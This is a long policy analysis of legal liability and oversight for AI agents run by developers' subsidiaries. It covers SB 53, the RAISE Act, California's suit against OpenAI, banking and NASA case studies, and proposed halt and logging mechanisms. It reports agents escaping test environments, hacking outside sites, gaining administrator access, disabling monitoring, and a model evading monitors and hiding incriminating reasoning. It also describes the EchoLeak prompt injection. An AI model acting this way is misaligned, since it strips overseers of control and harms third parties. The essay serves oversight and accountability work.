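A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If a subsidiary's engineer discovers the incident and tells nobody at the developer, a court would have to decide whether her knowledge counts as the developer's. The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but it would not cover the haulage company's lost bookings.

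New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and the two treat affiliates' revenue and risks from internal use the same way. The RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that moves its agents to a subsidiary keeps its duties under this law too, but a slow report from the subsidiary is more likely to make it miss the shorter deadline.

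SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies if the companies had arranged it to avoid liability unreasonably and the arrangement would frustrate recovery of damages or penalties. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

| Law | Who owes the main duties | Does moving agents to another company change that? |
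|---|---|---|
| Negligence law in California | Each company for its own conduct and its employees' | Yes, for mistakes in running the agent; no, for faults in the model |
| EU AI Act, model duties | The model's provider | No, unless the other company substantially retrains the model |
| EU AI Act, system duties | The system's provider and its deployer | Often |
| SB 53 | The company that trained the model | No, but it may change which reports cover the agents |
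| RAISE Act | The company that trained the model | No, with the same uncertainty about reports |

A corporate group could shift more of its duties by having a subsidiary train the next model. The subsidiary would then be the frontier developer, and its parent might have no duties under SB 53 unless the parent had also trained a model or initiated the training of one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

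California's first lawsuit over the 2026 hacking incidents relies on older and broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first state lawsuit specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

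California's first claim against OpenAI is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

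The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

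Some of the allegations concern the period after OpenAI had promised improvements. California alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

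California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and they may not all have been successful attacks on outsiders. The figure is consistent with OpenAI's statement in October that it had notified more than 100 organisations, since one incident can affect several.

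Part of the dispute is about OpenAI's duty to explain the incidents. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeated obstruction.

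OpenAI disputes that account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) relays a statement to CNBC in which the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said it would keep working with the attorney general, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. The incidents at Irregular support the point that other developers have had the problem, but that would not be a defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

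California is seeking an injunction, an order that OpenAI end the alleged nuisance, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI said it was spending each day on reviewing past runs.

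Courts can count violations differently, especially when a claim involves deception. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted each misleading communication as a violation, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022. The injunction could still matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, since it could change how the company tests its models.

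As of late November, no court had ruled on either claim, and there were no reports of a formal answer from OpenAI. A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint. According to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter on 22 November.

### Why the choice of defendants matters

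OpenAI consists of several legal entities, including OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. In April 2025, the nonprofit's board oversaw a for-profit subsidiary that made ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). After a restructuring that October, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group but kept the power to appoint and remove its directors.

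California named only the Foundation and the Group, along with 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants it may identify later. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), in a private suit in the same San Francisco court, names Altman, the Foundation, the Group, and two limited liability companies, OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Holdings.

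Suing the entities at the top would help the state if it won an injunction. An order against one operating subsidiary might let OpenAI run similar tests in another, although courts can act against people who knowingly help a defendant evade an order. An order against the Group would require it to use its control over its subsidiaries, wherever the agents ran. An order against the Foundation would bind the body that can replace the Group's directors. Bonta's office already knew both entities because it had negotiated safety commitments with OpenAI during the restructuring.

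The choice also means that California would need evidence of what the Foundation itself did, such as approving a misleading statement or overseeing the tests. Californian courts do not impose vicarious liability under the Unfair Competition Law, so a company does not violate it merely because another company did. In *Emery v. Visa International* (2002), an appeals court required that a defendant itself take part in the practices and control them. The Foundation's involvement may be easier to prove because its safety and security committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices.

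Nuisance law has a looser test for liability. Californian courts have held that liability depends on whether a defendant created or helped create the nuisance, regardless of whether it still controls the source. Both defendants could still argue that another entity employed the researchers and owned the machines, and the state could then try to add that entity in place of one of the Doe defendants.

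Neither claim depends on a separate unit having run the agents. Bonta blames OpenAI's internal culture, which he says put growth before safety, and the alleged failures occurred in the company's own research. The suit tests whether old laws can apply to the leaders of an AI company. A victory for California would not show that separate reporting lines caused the attacks.

### Does existing law reach the controlling company?

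Those who think existing law is adequate can point out that much of the harm begins with the developer's own conduct. The company that trains the model decides how to test it, what to disclose and whether to monitor its use. A plaintiff who proves that one of those decisions was negligent does not need to pierce the corporate veil, and in California each defendant may have to pay the whole economic loss. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers face considerable exposure under existing law if they fail to take adequate precautions. The duties in SB 53 and the model duties in the EU AI Act are also hard to avoid, because they apply to the company that trained or supplied the model.

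The case for holding the parent liable is strongest when the model works as well as any competitor's and the subsidiary runs it badly. The parent was not negligent in training the model, and owning shares in the subsidiary does not make it liable. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), argued that limited liability encourages excessive risk because victims of accidents never agreed to it. A bank can demand a guarantee from the parent before it lends to a subsidiary, but the haulage company did not choose to deal with the subsidiary. The parent would keep most of the profit in good years and could lose no more than its investment in a disaster.

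Better evidence would help close other gaps, but not that one. A victim has to learn which company's agent caused the damage, obtain logs that may belong to three companies, and show what a better safeguard would have prevented. California's attorney general has subpoena powers, yet he says OpenAI withheld most of what he asked for. A haulage company with a $2 million loss would have far less money to pursue such records, and might settle with the wholesaler without learning what the developer knew.

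Existing law probably makes the developer liable in the haulage case, because the developer knew of the weakness and suppressed the warning. If the developer hadn't known of any weakness, and the subsidiary's engineer had ignored a clear instruction about logins, probably only the subsidiary and the client would be liable. That result is fair if the subsidiary can pay, but otherwise the victim bears the loss. Legislators could address this by requiring insurance or a guarantee from the parent company before a subsidiary runs agents with access to other companies' systems.

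## Whether separation itself is the cause

There appears to be no published study of whether agents in separate units cause more harm than agents in a developer's main structure. The claim that they do rests on an argument and on failures in other industries that resemble the situation in some respects. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer's safety staff see less of what agents do in a separate unit than in the main structure.
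2. What the safety staff do not see, they correct late.
3. Agents act fast enough for a late correction to be costly.
4. Separation therefore raises the risk of harm, unless something compensates for it.

### Sight, delay and speed

In some units, separation limits what the developer's safety staff can see by design. Anthropic cannot read what the defence department asks Claude Gov, however diligent its safety staff are. Separation explains less about Irregular's tests, because Anthropic had the transcripts for months and did not search them. The comparison also depends on how much safety staff see within the normal chain of command, and Anthropic's staff read only a tiny share of the transcripts its monitors flag. A subsidiary that sends every log to the same monitors is as visible as the research division, and an engineer at a client's site may notice things that no monitor would.

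The claim about late correction assumes that the safety staff make the corrections. That is true of a flaw in the model, since only the developer can retrain it. But a client's administrator can withdraw a permission without asking the developer, and Irregular says it fixed its own test machines. Seeing a problem also does not guarantee a quick correction. At OpenAI, a run continued for hours after a person had begun to review the alarm.

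How much separation adds to the harm depends partly on how fast the harm happens. Suppose an agent deletes 100 records a minute from a database of a million. If the developer's own staff would halt it after 20 minutes, but halting it through another company takes 80, separation leads to the loss of another 6,000 records. If the database holds only 1,000 records, the agent empties it in ten minutes, before either halt, so separation makes no difference. A narrower permission or an automatic block would have helped in both cases. Separation therefore matters most for harm that builds up over hours or months, and for faults that recur at one client after another.

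The conclusion is hard to refute as it stands, because even if a subsidiary's agents behave well for ten years, a defender can always say that something must have compensated for the separation. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to name the compensating measures beforehand, such as the developer receiving the unit's logs and being able to halt its agents.

Separation could also reduce risk in ways the argument leaves out. According to California, agents gained administrator-level access to systems inside OpenAI. That would have been harder from a subsidiary with no accounts on those systems. A client may also watch an agent more closely than the agent's developer would, because the client's own records are at risk.

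### Barings

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of losses by one trader, Nick Leeson. He ran a subsidiary in Singapore, where he bet on the direction of Japanese markets and hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. His managers thought he was buying futures contracts on one exchange and selling them on another to profit from small price differences, at little risk.

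In July 1995, the government published the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*. The bank had a matrix structure, in which an employee reports to several managers at once. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the inquiry, says that this structure made it unclear who was responsible for overseeing Leeson and that, with hindsight, nobody seemed to be. Many of the managers the inquiry interviewed denied that he reported to them, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. The inquiry found that no one in management accepted responsibility for his activities between October 1993 and the start of 1995.

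Several other failures would have been dangerous under any reporting line. Leeson ran both trading and the back office, which processed the paperwork, so he could falsify the records of his own trades. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, told Parliament that London had sent money to Singapore without independently checking the requests (Hansard, 1995). Barings believed it was lending clients more than £300 million, though those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings did not make the change. The South China Morning Post reported that inspectors for Singapore's finance ministry also blamed senior executives' poor understanding of the futures business.

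A single clear supervisor would have had a duty to question Leeson, but Leeson could forge the answers. Separating trading from settlement would probably have exposed him no matter who supervised him. A settlements clerk in Singapore asked him about a discrepancy on 23 February, and he fled that night when he could not explain it.

The unclear reporting lines do help to explain why nobody used the available evidence. Clarke said that staff in London had some information about the hidden account but never analysed it. The Independent reported that senior managers went three years without knowing of the account, then found it within hours of Leeson's disappearance. As with the assumed watcher, several managers could have looked, but none thought it was their job.

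Barings also shows how much late detection can cost. At the end of 1994, the hidden losses were a little over £200 million and the group had about £350 million in capital. The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the losses then. Eight weeks later they had reached £827 million. About a quarter of the eventual loss came on a single day, so a monthly review could have missed most of it.

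Barings, however, is weaker evidence against separate units than it looks. Leeson's reporting lines all led to managers at Barings, but there were several of these managers and none was clearly in charge. That can happen as easily inside a developer's main structure as outside it. The closest parallel among AI developers is an engineer on loan to a subsidiary, whose old and new managers may each think the other is checking her agents. A subsidiary would not have this problem if it had one head who knew she was responsible for its agents, even if she reported to nobody at the developer.

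### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan Chase made its Chief Investment Office a separate unit in 2005 to invest deposits it did not need for other purposes. In 2012 the office's London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructed the losses from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded conversations and message exchanges.

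JPMorgan's own task force concluded that the bank had scrutinized this office less rigorously than the businesses that dealt with clients. The office managed about $350 billion but had no chief risk officer until January 2012, and when the Subcommittee asked who had held the post in 2011, managers gave different names. It also had no concentration limits, which cap the size of a position, although JPMorgan's investment bank commonly applied them to the same contracts.

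The contrast with the investment bank is the closest either banking case comes to a controlled comparison, because both units belonged to the same company and traded the same products. But the units differed in more than their position within the company. The Chief Investment Office had no outside clients to complain about it, and the Subcommittee thought that four years of profits on its credit portfolio had made its risk managers complacent.

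A lack of information does not explain most of what followed. The office broke its risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and staff routinely reported this to managers at the office and the bank. In January the office exceeded the whole bank's limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, learned of it. In February another measure showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, but staff at the office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

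Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer temporarily raised the bank's limit instead of ordering the traders to sell. The bank's central reviewers then hurriedly approved a new formula for value at risk, which cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million overnight. Nobody lowered the office's limit to match, and by the end of March the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion. The people who loosened the controls were at the top and centre of the bank and had full authority over the unit.

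Separation did help the traders hide some of their losses for longer. From late January they valued their contracts at the more favourable end of the range of market prices, while the investment bank valued identical contracts near the middle. Objections from trading partners exposed the discrepancy. In May the bank's deputy chief risk officer ordered the office to use the investment bank's method. If both units had always used the same method, the traders would have had to hide the losses some other way.

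The case also includes a change of reporting line, which is rare in this kind of evidence. Peter Weiland, the office's senior risk officer, at first reported to Ina Drew, who ran the office and supervised its top traders. Regulators objected, and in 2009 the bank had him report primarily to its chief risk officer and secondarily to Drew. Weiland told the Subcommittee that this had "not really" made a practical difference.

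One reason may be that the change was mostly on paper. Drew had hired Weiland, and she still wrote his performance review for 2010. The task force found that Weiland and others felt accountable first to the office's managers and unable to act as risk managers elsewhere in the bank did. The episode therefore can't show what a real transfer of authority would have achieved.

The Chief Investment Office would not count as a separate unit under the four questions used for AI agents. Drew reported to Dimon, who also commanded the bank's risk staff and could settle any dispute between her and them. Her office was in the same position as the twelve researchers who answered directly to the chief executive. Its losses are evidence that a unit with a powerful head can escape effective control while remaining in the main structure.

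### Separate units that succeeded

Lockheed's Skunk Works is the best-known example of a company benefiting from separation. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson set up the group in 1943 and kept it apart from the rest of the company. It designed and built the prototype of the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and later produced the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes.

Johnson wrote down rules for running such a group. Its manager should have "practically complete control" of the project and report to a division president or someone more senior. The project should have as few people as possible and require few written reports, though its staff should record important work thoroughly. Johnson also wanted the military customer to have its own small project office and stay in daily contact. His engineers were therefore free of most of Lockheed's bureaucracy but still supervised, both by a manager who reported to senior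 executives and by an expert customer who knew what they were doing.

The Skunk Works is evidence that separation can make engineers faster, and speed is also the reason OpenAI gives for the Deployment Company. It is much weaker evidence about safety. Lockheed's chief test pilot, Milo Burcham, died in an early P-80 in October 1944 after a fuel pump failed, but pilots at other companies also died in early jets, and there is no matched group of ordinary Lockheed projects to compare accident rates with. Aircraft also differ from AI agents in that they stay on the ground until someone decides to fly them, while an agent may be working in a client's database on its first day.

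*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) offers broader evidence from 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations in 15 business units across nine industries. It sorts the attempts by how the company organised the work, and counts an attempt as a success if the product did well commercially or the company put what it learned to practical use.

| Design | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
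|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team, within the company but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team, outside both the company's organisation and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| "Ambidextrous": a separate unit joined to the rest by the senior managers | 15 | More than 90% |

The ambidextrous units had their own staff, procedures and culture, but their heads belonged to the company's regular management hierarchy. At the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision, the new units had their own research, finance and marketing, and all their leaders reported to one vice president. Of eight projects that began under another design and switched to this one, seven improved substantially. The companies' existing businesses also held steady or improved in almost every case.

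The difference is large, but the figures need care. A quarter of seven is not a whole number, so the 25% is either rounded from two successes or based on a different count. Success may also have influenced how projects were organised, because senior managers are more likely to stay close to a project that is going well. Companies also tend to reorganise projects that are doing badly, some of which would have recovered anyway.

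Even at face value, the study does not support putting units that run AI agents outside the normal chain of command. The ambidextrous units did their daily work separately but stayed within that chain. The unsupported teams came closest to being outside it, and all four failed. O'Reilly and Tushman also measured innovation and business results, not accidents, so the study can support a company's reasons for creating a separate unit without showing that its agents would be safe.

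USA Today's experience suggests that a reporting line to the top is not enough to make the rest of a company cooperate with a separate unit. The newspaper launched its website in 1995 as an independent group on a different floor. The group's head sat on the publisher's executive team, but her colleagues saw her as a competitor and shared little with her. Cooperation improved after 2000, when the publisher appointed a new head, held daily meetings across the units and tied executives' bonuses to all the units' results. A developer's subsidiary might likewise be represented at the right meetings and still learn nothing useful from the safety staff.

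### Operators and checkers

The most forceful official call for independence came after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but programme managers did not obtain them.

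The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam strike. The shuttle programme was responsible for its own costs and schedule and also decided when a shuttle could fly without meeting a technical requirement. The board recommended giving that decision to an independent technical authority, which would also set the standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

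The board had reason to insist on the funding. After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, a presidential commission had asked NASA for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created the office, but the board found that it lacked that authority and that the programmes and centres still funded the safety staff who were meant to check them. Like Weiland at JPMorgan, these staff had a new position in the organisation but still depended on the people they supervised.

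The board's call for a new body outside the programme's chain of command is compatible with the argument against separate units. That body, the technical authority, would have been a checker, which judges whether someone else's work is safe to continue, whereas the units that run a developer's agents are operators. A checker needs independence because the operator could otherwise overrule her, cut her budget or write her appraisal. Independence has nearly the opposite effect for an operator, because it puts her out of reach of people who could see a mistake and stop it.

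The distinction also changes what the banking cases show. Leeson was the operator and also controlled the back office that was supposed to check him, while Weiland was a checker who depended on the operator. Both banks needed more separation between operator and checker, but Barings also needed less separation between Leeson and whichever manager was supposed to direct him. Moving a subsidiary's agents back into an AI developer's main structure would therefore achieve little if the safety staff there answered to the executive whose agents they were checking.

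Independence can also make a checker less effective, because someone who works far from the engineers may not understand what she sees, and they may tell her less. The *Columbia* board proposed a technical body staffed with experts rather than an outside panel, and it separately asked NASA to reorganise the office meant to integrate the shuttle programme's parts. It wanted both independent checks and closer coordination among the operators.

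### The contracted tester

A contracted tester such as Irregular checks the developer's work by judging how dangerous a model is. It is also an operator when it runs that model as an agent on its own machines, and its agents can break into a third party's website just as any other operator's can.

A tester should be able to reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing its next contract, but when it operates agents itself, someone outside the team should check its network settings and be able to halt the agents. In 2026 the arrangements at Irregular were partly the reverse. Anthropic left the machines' settings to Irregular, while Irregular held back its public statement until its customers had commented. That statement concerned incidents, not test results, and there is no sign that any developer altered Irregular's findings.

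In practice the roles are hard to separate. A developer that can halt a test could do so when its model is doing badly. If it reads the transcripts as they come in, it also learns the test questions and might train its next model on them. A tester could reduce the first risk by agreeing that the developer may halt a run only for a reason both sides can verify, such as traffic leaving a sealed network. The second risk would remain unless the tester had someone other than the developer monitor the transcripts.

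So the distinction still holds for the tester, but it applies to activities rather than whole organisations, because the same company's independence can be valuable when it reports its findings and dangerous when it runs its servers.

### Incidents inside the main structure

Sceptics can object that the worst known incidents did not depend on a separate unit. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face during the company's own evaluations. Anthropic found misconfigured environments in its internal tests as well as at Irregular.

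These cases show that serious incidents can happen without separation. They do not show that separation is harmless, because developers probably run most of their agents in their main structures. Suppose 95 million runs take place in main structures, with one incident per million, and 5 million in separate units, with five per million. The main structures would have 95 incidents and the separate units 25. Counting only incidents would make the main structures look more dangerous, even though incidents were five times as likely per run in the separate units.

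The objection is stronger when it concerns causes. The in-house incidents happened because experimental models had reduced safeguards, there were no alarms, and nobody had searched the logs. The same conditions existed at Irregular, and they could explain most of what happened there even if the reporting lines played no part. Developers also hire testers to run hacking exercises, which are riskier than processing invoices. A high incident rate among testers might therefore reflect their work, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate at a consulting subsidiary.

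### What it would take to measure the effect

A fair comparison would give two groups of teams the same model, permissions, monitors and tasks. The team heads in one group would report within the developer's main structure, and those in the other would report outside it. Researchers would count incidents per run and record how long people took to notice and halt each one. Ideally they would assign teams to the groups at random, because developers might otherwise create separate units for the riskiest work, or for the safest.

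Incidents are so rare that the groups would have to be huge. Anthropic's search found about four bad runs in 100,000. If the main structure had that rate, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 550,000 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The real number would be higher because bad runs come in clusters. Four of the six that Anthropic found involved the same company.

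Delays would be easier to study. A developer could have agents in both kinds of unit commit a harmless violation, such as contacting a forbidden address that the developer itself owns, and time how long staff take to halt them. If the typical time was 20 minutes in one group and 80 in the other, a few dozen drills would probably reveal the difference. The drills would test the claims about visibility and late correction, but not how much harm the delay causes.

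Researchers could also study reorganisations by following a unit before and after its head gets a new boss, and comparing it with a similar unit whose reporting line stays the same. But other things usually change at the same time. When Meta separated from Manus, the agent lost access to Meta's internal data in the same months as it changed owners, so any fall in incidents could have come from the narrower access.

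The public record can't substitute for such studies. Developers do not publish how many runs each unit conducts, so incident counts can't be converted into rates. They also count differently, as the competing totals for Irregular and OpenAI show. Accounts of an incident seldom mention who the team's manager reported to.

The record of incidents is also least complete where monitoring is weakest. Developers found most of the known cases only by searching old transcripts. A unit whose logs nobody searches will report few incidents, however its agents behave, and a unit that installs better monitors may appear to get worse. Incidents on classified networks may never become public.

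## Mechanisms for seeing, stopping and assigning agents

If a separate unit's agents are riskier because the developer is slow to notice and stop them, speeding up both steps should remove much of the added risk without moving the unit into the normal chain of command. Eight mechanisms for doing this are an agent register, a distinct identity for each agent, logs copied outside the unit, authority for someone outside the unit to stop agents, a named owner, a safety officer inside the unit, a written agreement on notification, and safety conditions on access to the model. Only the safety officer needs a new reporting line.

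### How long a halt takes

An invented example shows what delay costs. A developer's subsidiary runs an agent that updates customers' addresses for an insurance broker, making 120 changes an hour. At 9 p.m. the agent starts reading from the wrong column, and every later change is an error. Before the errors stop, someone has to notice them, find the person in charge of the agent, decide to halt it, and revoke its access. The number of errors is:

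*actions before the halt = action rate × (time to detect + time to find the owner + time to decide + time to revoke access)*

| Step | Slow case | Errors | Fast case | Errors | What shortens the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 hours | 720 | 10 minutes | 20 | Logs copied to outside monitors; a safety officer in the unit |
| Find the owner | 2 hours | 240 | 5 minutes | 10 | The register, the agent's identity, a named owner, a list of contacts |
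| Decide | 1 hour | 120 | 5 minutes | 10 | Outside stop authority; rules agreed beforehand |
| Revoke access | 30 minutes | 60 | 2 minutes | 4 | A separate login for each agent; control of access to the model |
| Total | 9.5 hours | 1,140 | 22 minutes | 44 | |

Detection accounts for most of the errors in the slow case, but the developer also has reason to spend part of its budget on the three later steps. If it cut detection time to ten minutes and changed nothing else, 440 errors would remain, 420 of them from those steps. Speeding up only the later steps would leave 744.

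The formula counts actions, which can differ greatly in the harm they do. An agent can delete a whole table in one action, before anyone could halt it. The formula also assumes a steady rate and a single agent. If the subsidiary had installed the same faulty agent at 50 brokers, the slow case would produce 57,000 errors.

### The agent register

An agent register lists every agent in operation, with its owner, permissions, model and purpose. Before starting an agent, the unit's engineer files an entry and receives a number for it. She updates the entry when the agent gets a new permission, model or owner, and closes it when the work ends. The developer's safety staff can read every entry. In the broker's case, someone on night duty at the developer could search for the agent that updates addresses and find a name and telephone number in minutes.

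A register mainly helps by revealing agents that overseers don't know about and so can't monitor. Maintaining it takes engineers' time, and describing every run by hand would take far too much. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August 2026. At that scale, each entry would have to cover a group of agents with the same owner, purpose and permissions, and software would add the individual runs. The register also needs protection, because someone who stole it could learn which agents can reach which databases.

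Registers go out of date, especially when a unit changes hands as quickly as Manus did. One remedy is to make entries expire, so that an agent loses its access unless its owner confirms the details every three months. This removes forgotten agents, but it will occasionally stop a useful one whose owner is on holiday. The software should therefore warn a deputy first.

Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026, makes it harder for engineers in a hurry to skip paperwork. A research job must get an ID from Control Room and send it with every request for model output (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). OpenAI also requires every job that runs agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to proceed. A developer could apply the same rule to a subsidiary's agents if it hosts the model they run on. The rule would not cover agents that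 run on another company's model, and finding those would take an audit.

### An identity for each agent

In the haulage case, the agent shared a login with other tasks. The booking system's records would have shown which login deleted the bookings but not which agent, and cancelling the login would have stopped the other tasks too. An agent that borrows an engineer's account is even harder to trace, because its actions look like hers.

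The alternative is to give each agent its own account. The register entry lists the databases the agent needs and what it may do in each. The client's administrator creates an account with only those permissions, and the system issues a password or digital key that expires after, say, an hour. The software renews the key while the register entry is valid. Cancelling the key takes a minute or two and cuts off only that agent. OpenAI lists agent identity among the controls it uses for its persistent agents, which keep running between tasks.

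An agent's account in a client's system does not help the owner of an outside website that the agent visits. To address this problem, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. With an identifier, the other party to an interaction can know that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues attached the identifier to a particular instance, such as one session with a model, because two instances of the same model can have different users, tools and instructions. The identifier can link to other information, such as who deployed the agent.

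With such an identifier, Services Australia might have been able to trace the requests to its Medicare portal without waiting for OpenAI's email, but only if it had noticed the requests and the agent's software had attached the identifier to them. Developers are unlikely to set that up in a test environment that is supposed to have no internet connection. Identifiers should work better for ordinary deployments, where an agent books deliveries or sends invoices and both companies want to know who they are dealing with.

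*Visibility into AI Agents* also warns that collecting this information could invade people's privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds it. A client may not want every supplier to learn which developer's agents it uses. An identifier could instead be a random number, which a supplier would send to a registrar to find the owner if something went wrong. That protects the client, but the supplier would have to wait for the registrar to respond.

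Tight permissions also make an agent somewhat less useful. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on Codex, its programming agent. Codex can change files in the project folder but has no network access, so it cannot upload private data or download software it legitimately needs. It can read files far outside the project, some of which may contain passwords or keys, because many programming tools depend on them. Engineers tend to widen access when they face a deadline, so they should give any temporary exception an end date.

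### Logs outside the unit

If a unit keeps the only record of what its agents do, the developer depends on the unit to notice problems and report them honestly, as Barings depended on Leeson. The software that runs the agents can prevent this by sending a copy of each step, as it happens, to a store that neither the unit nor its agents can alter. Automated monitors read the copy and alert a person on duty. This addresses the problem of unseen agents, and it also helps with assumed watchers if the duty roster names someone for each unit.

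In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify the records an investigator needs. They trace incidents to three kinds of cause, each requiring different evidence: how people built the system, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The last column of the table is an inference about who would hold that evidence if a subsidiary ran the agent at a client's site.

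| Record | What it includes | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, times and identifiers | The subsidiary; also the developer, for requests to a model it hosts |
| System documentation | The exact model version, how the developer trained it, and changes to the model or the surrounding software | The developer for the model, the subsidiary for the harness |
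| Tool information | Which tools the agent used, how it got access, what they returned, and their state before and afterwards | The client and the subsidiary |

At the broker, the activity logs would show when the agent first read the wrong column, but they might not show why. The best clue would be the developer's change log if it had updated the model that afternoon, or the tool information if the broker had rearranged its spreadsheet. An investigator with only one company's records could easily blame the wrong cause and leave the fault unfixed.

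Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories described what happened, but outsiders could not tell why the assistant followed the instructions or whether the fix was adequate without the logs, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's changes.

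Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, such as Anthropic's default of 30 days, and extend it when someone needs to investigate. Thirty days would have been too short for the earliest of Anthropic's breaches at Irregular, and perhaps for the Medicare breach. They also suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. Longer retention also seems appropriate for an agent whose developer cannot watch it directly.

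Outside monitors can fail even with complete logs. People read very few of the transcripts that monitors flag, so a warning about a subsidiary's agent could easily go unread. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely overall than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security rules, but that its reasoning included less incriminating information than Sol's. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that instructed it to. Monitors therefore need the record of an agent's actions, which is harder to misstate, as well as its reasoning.

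### Client confidentiality

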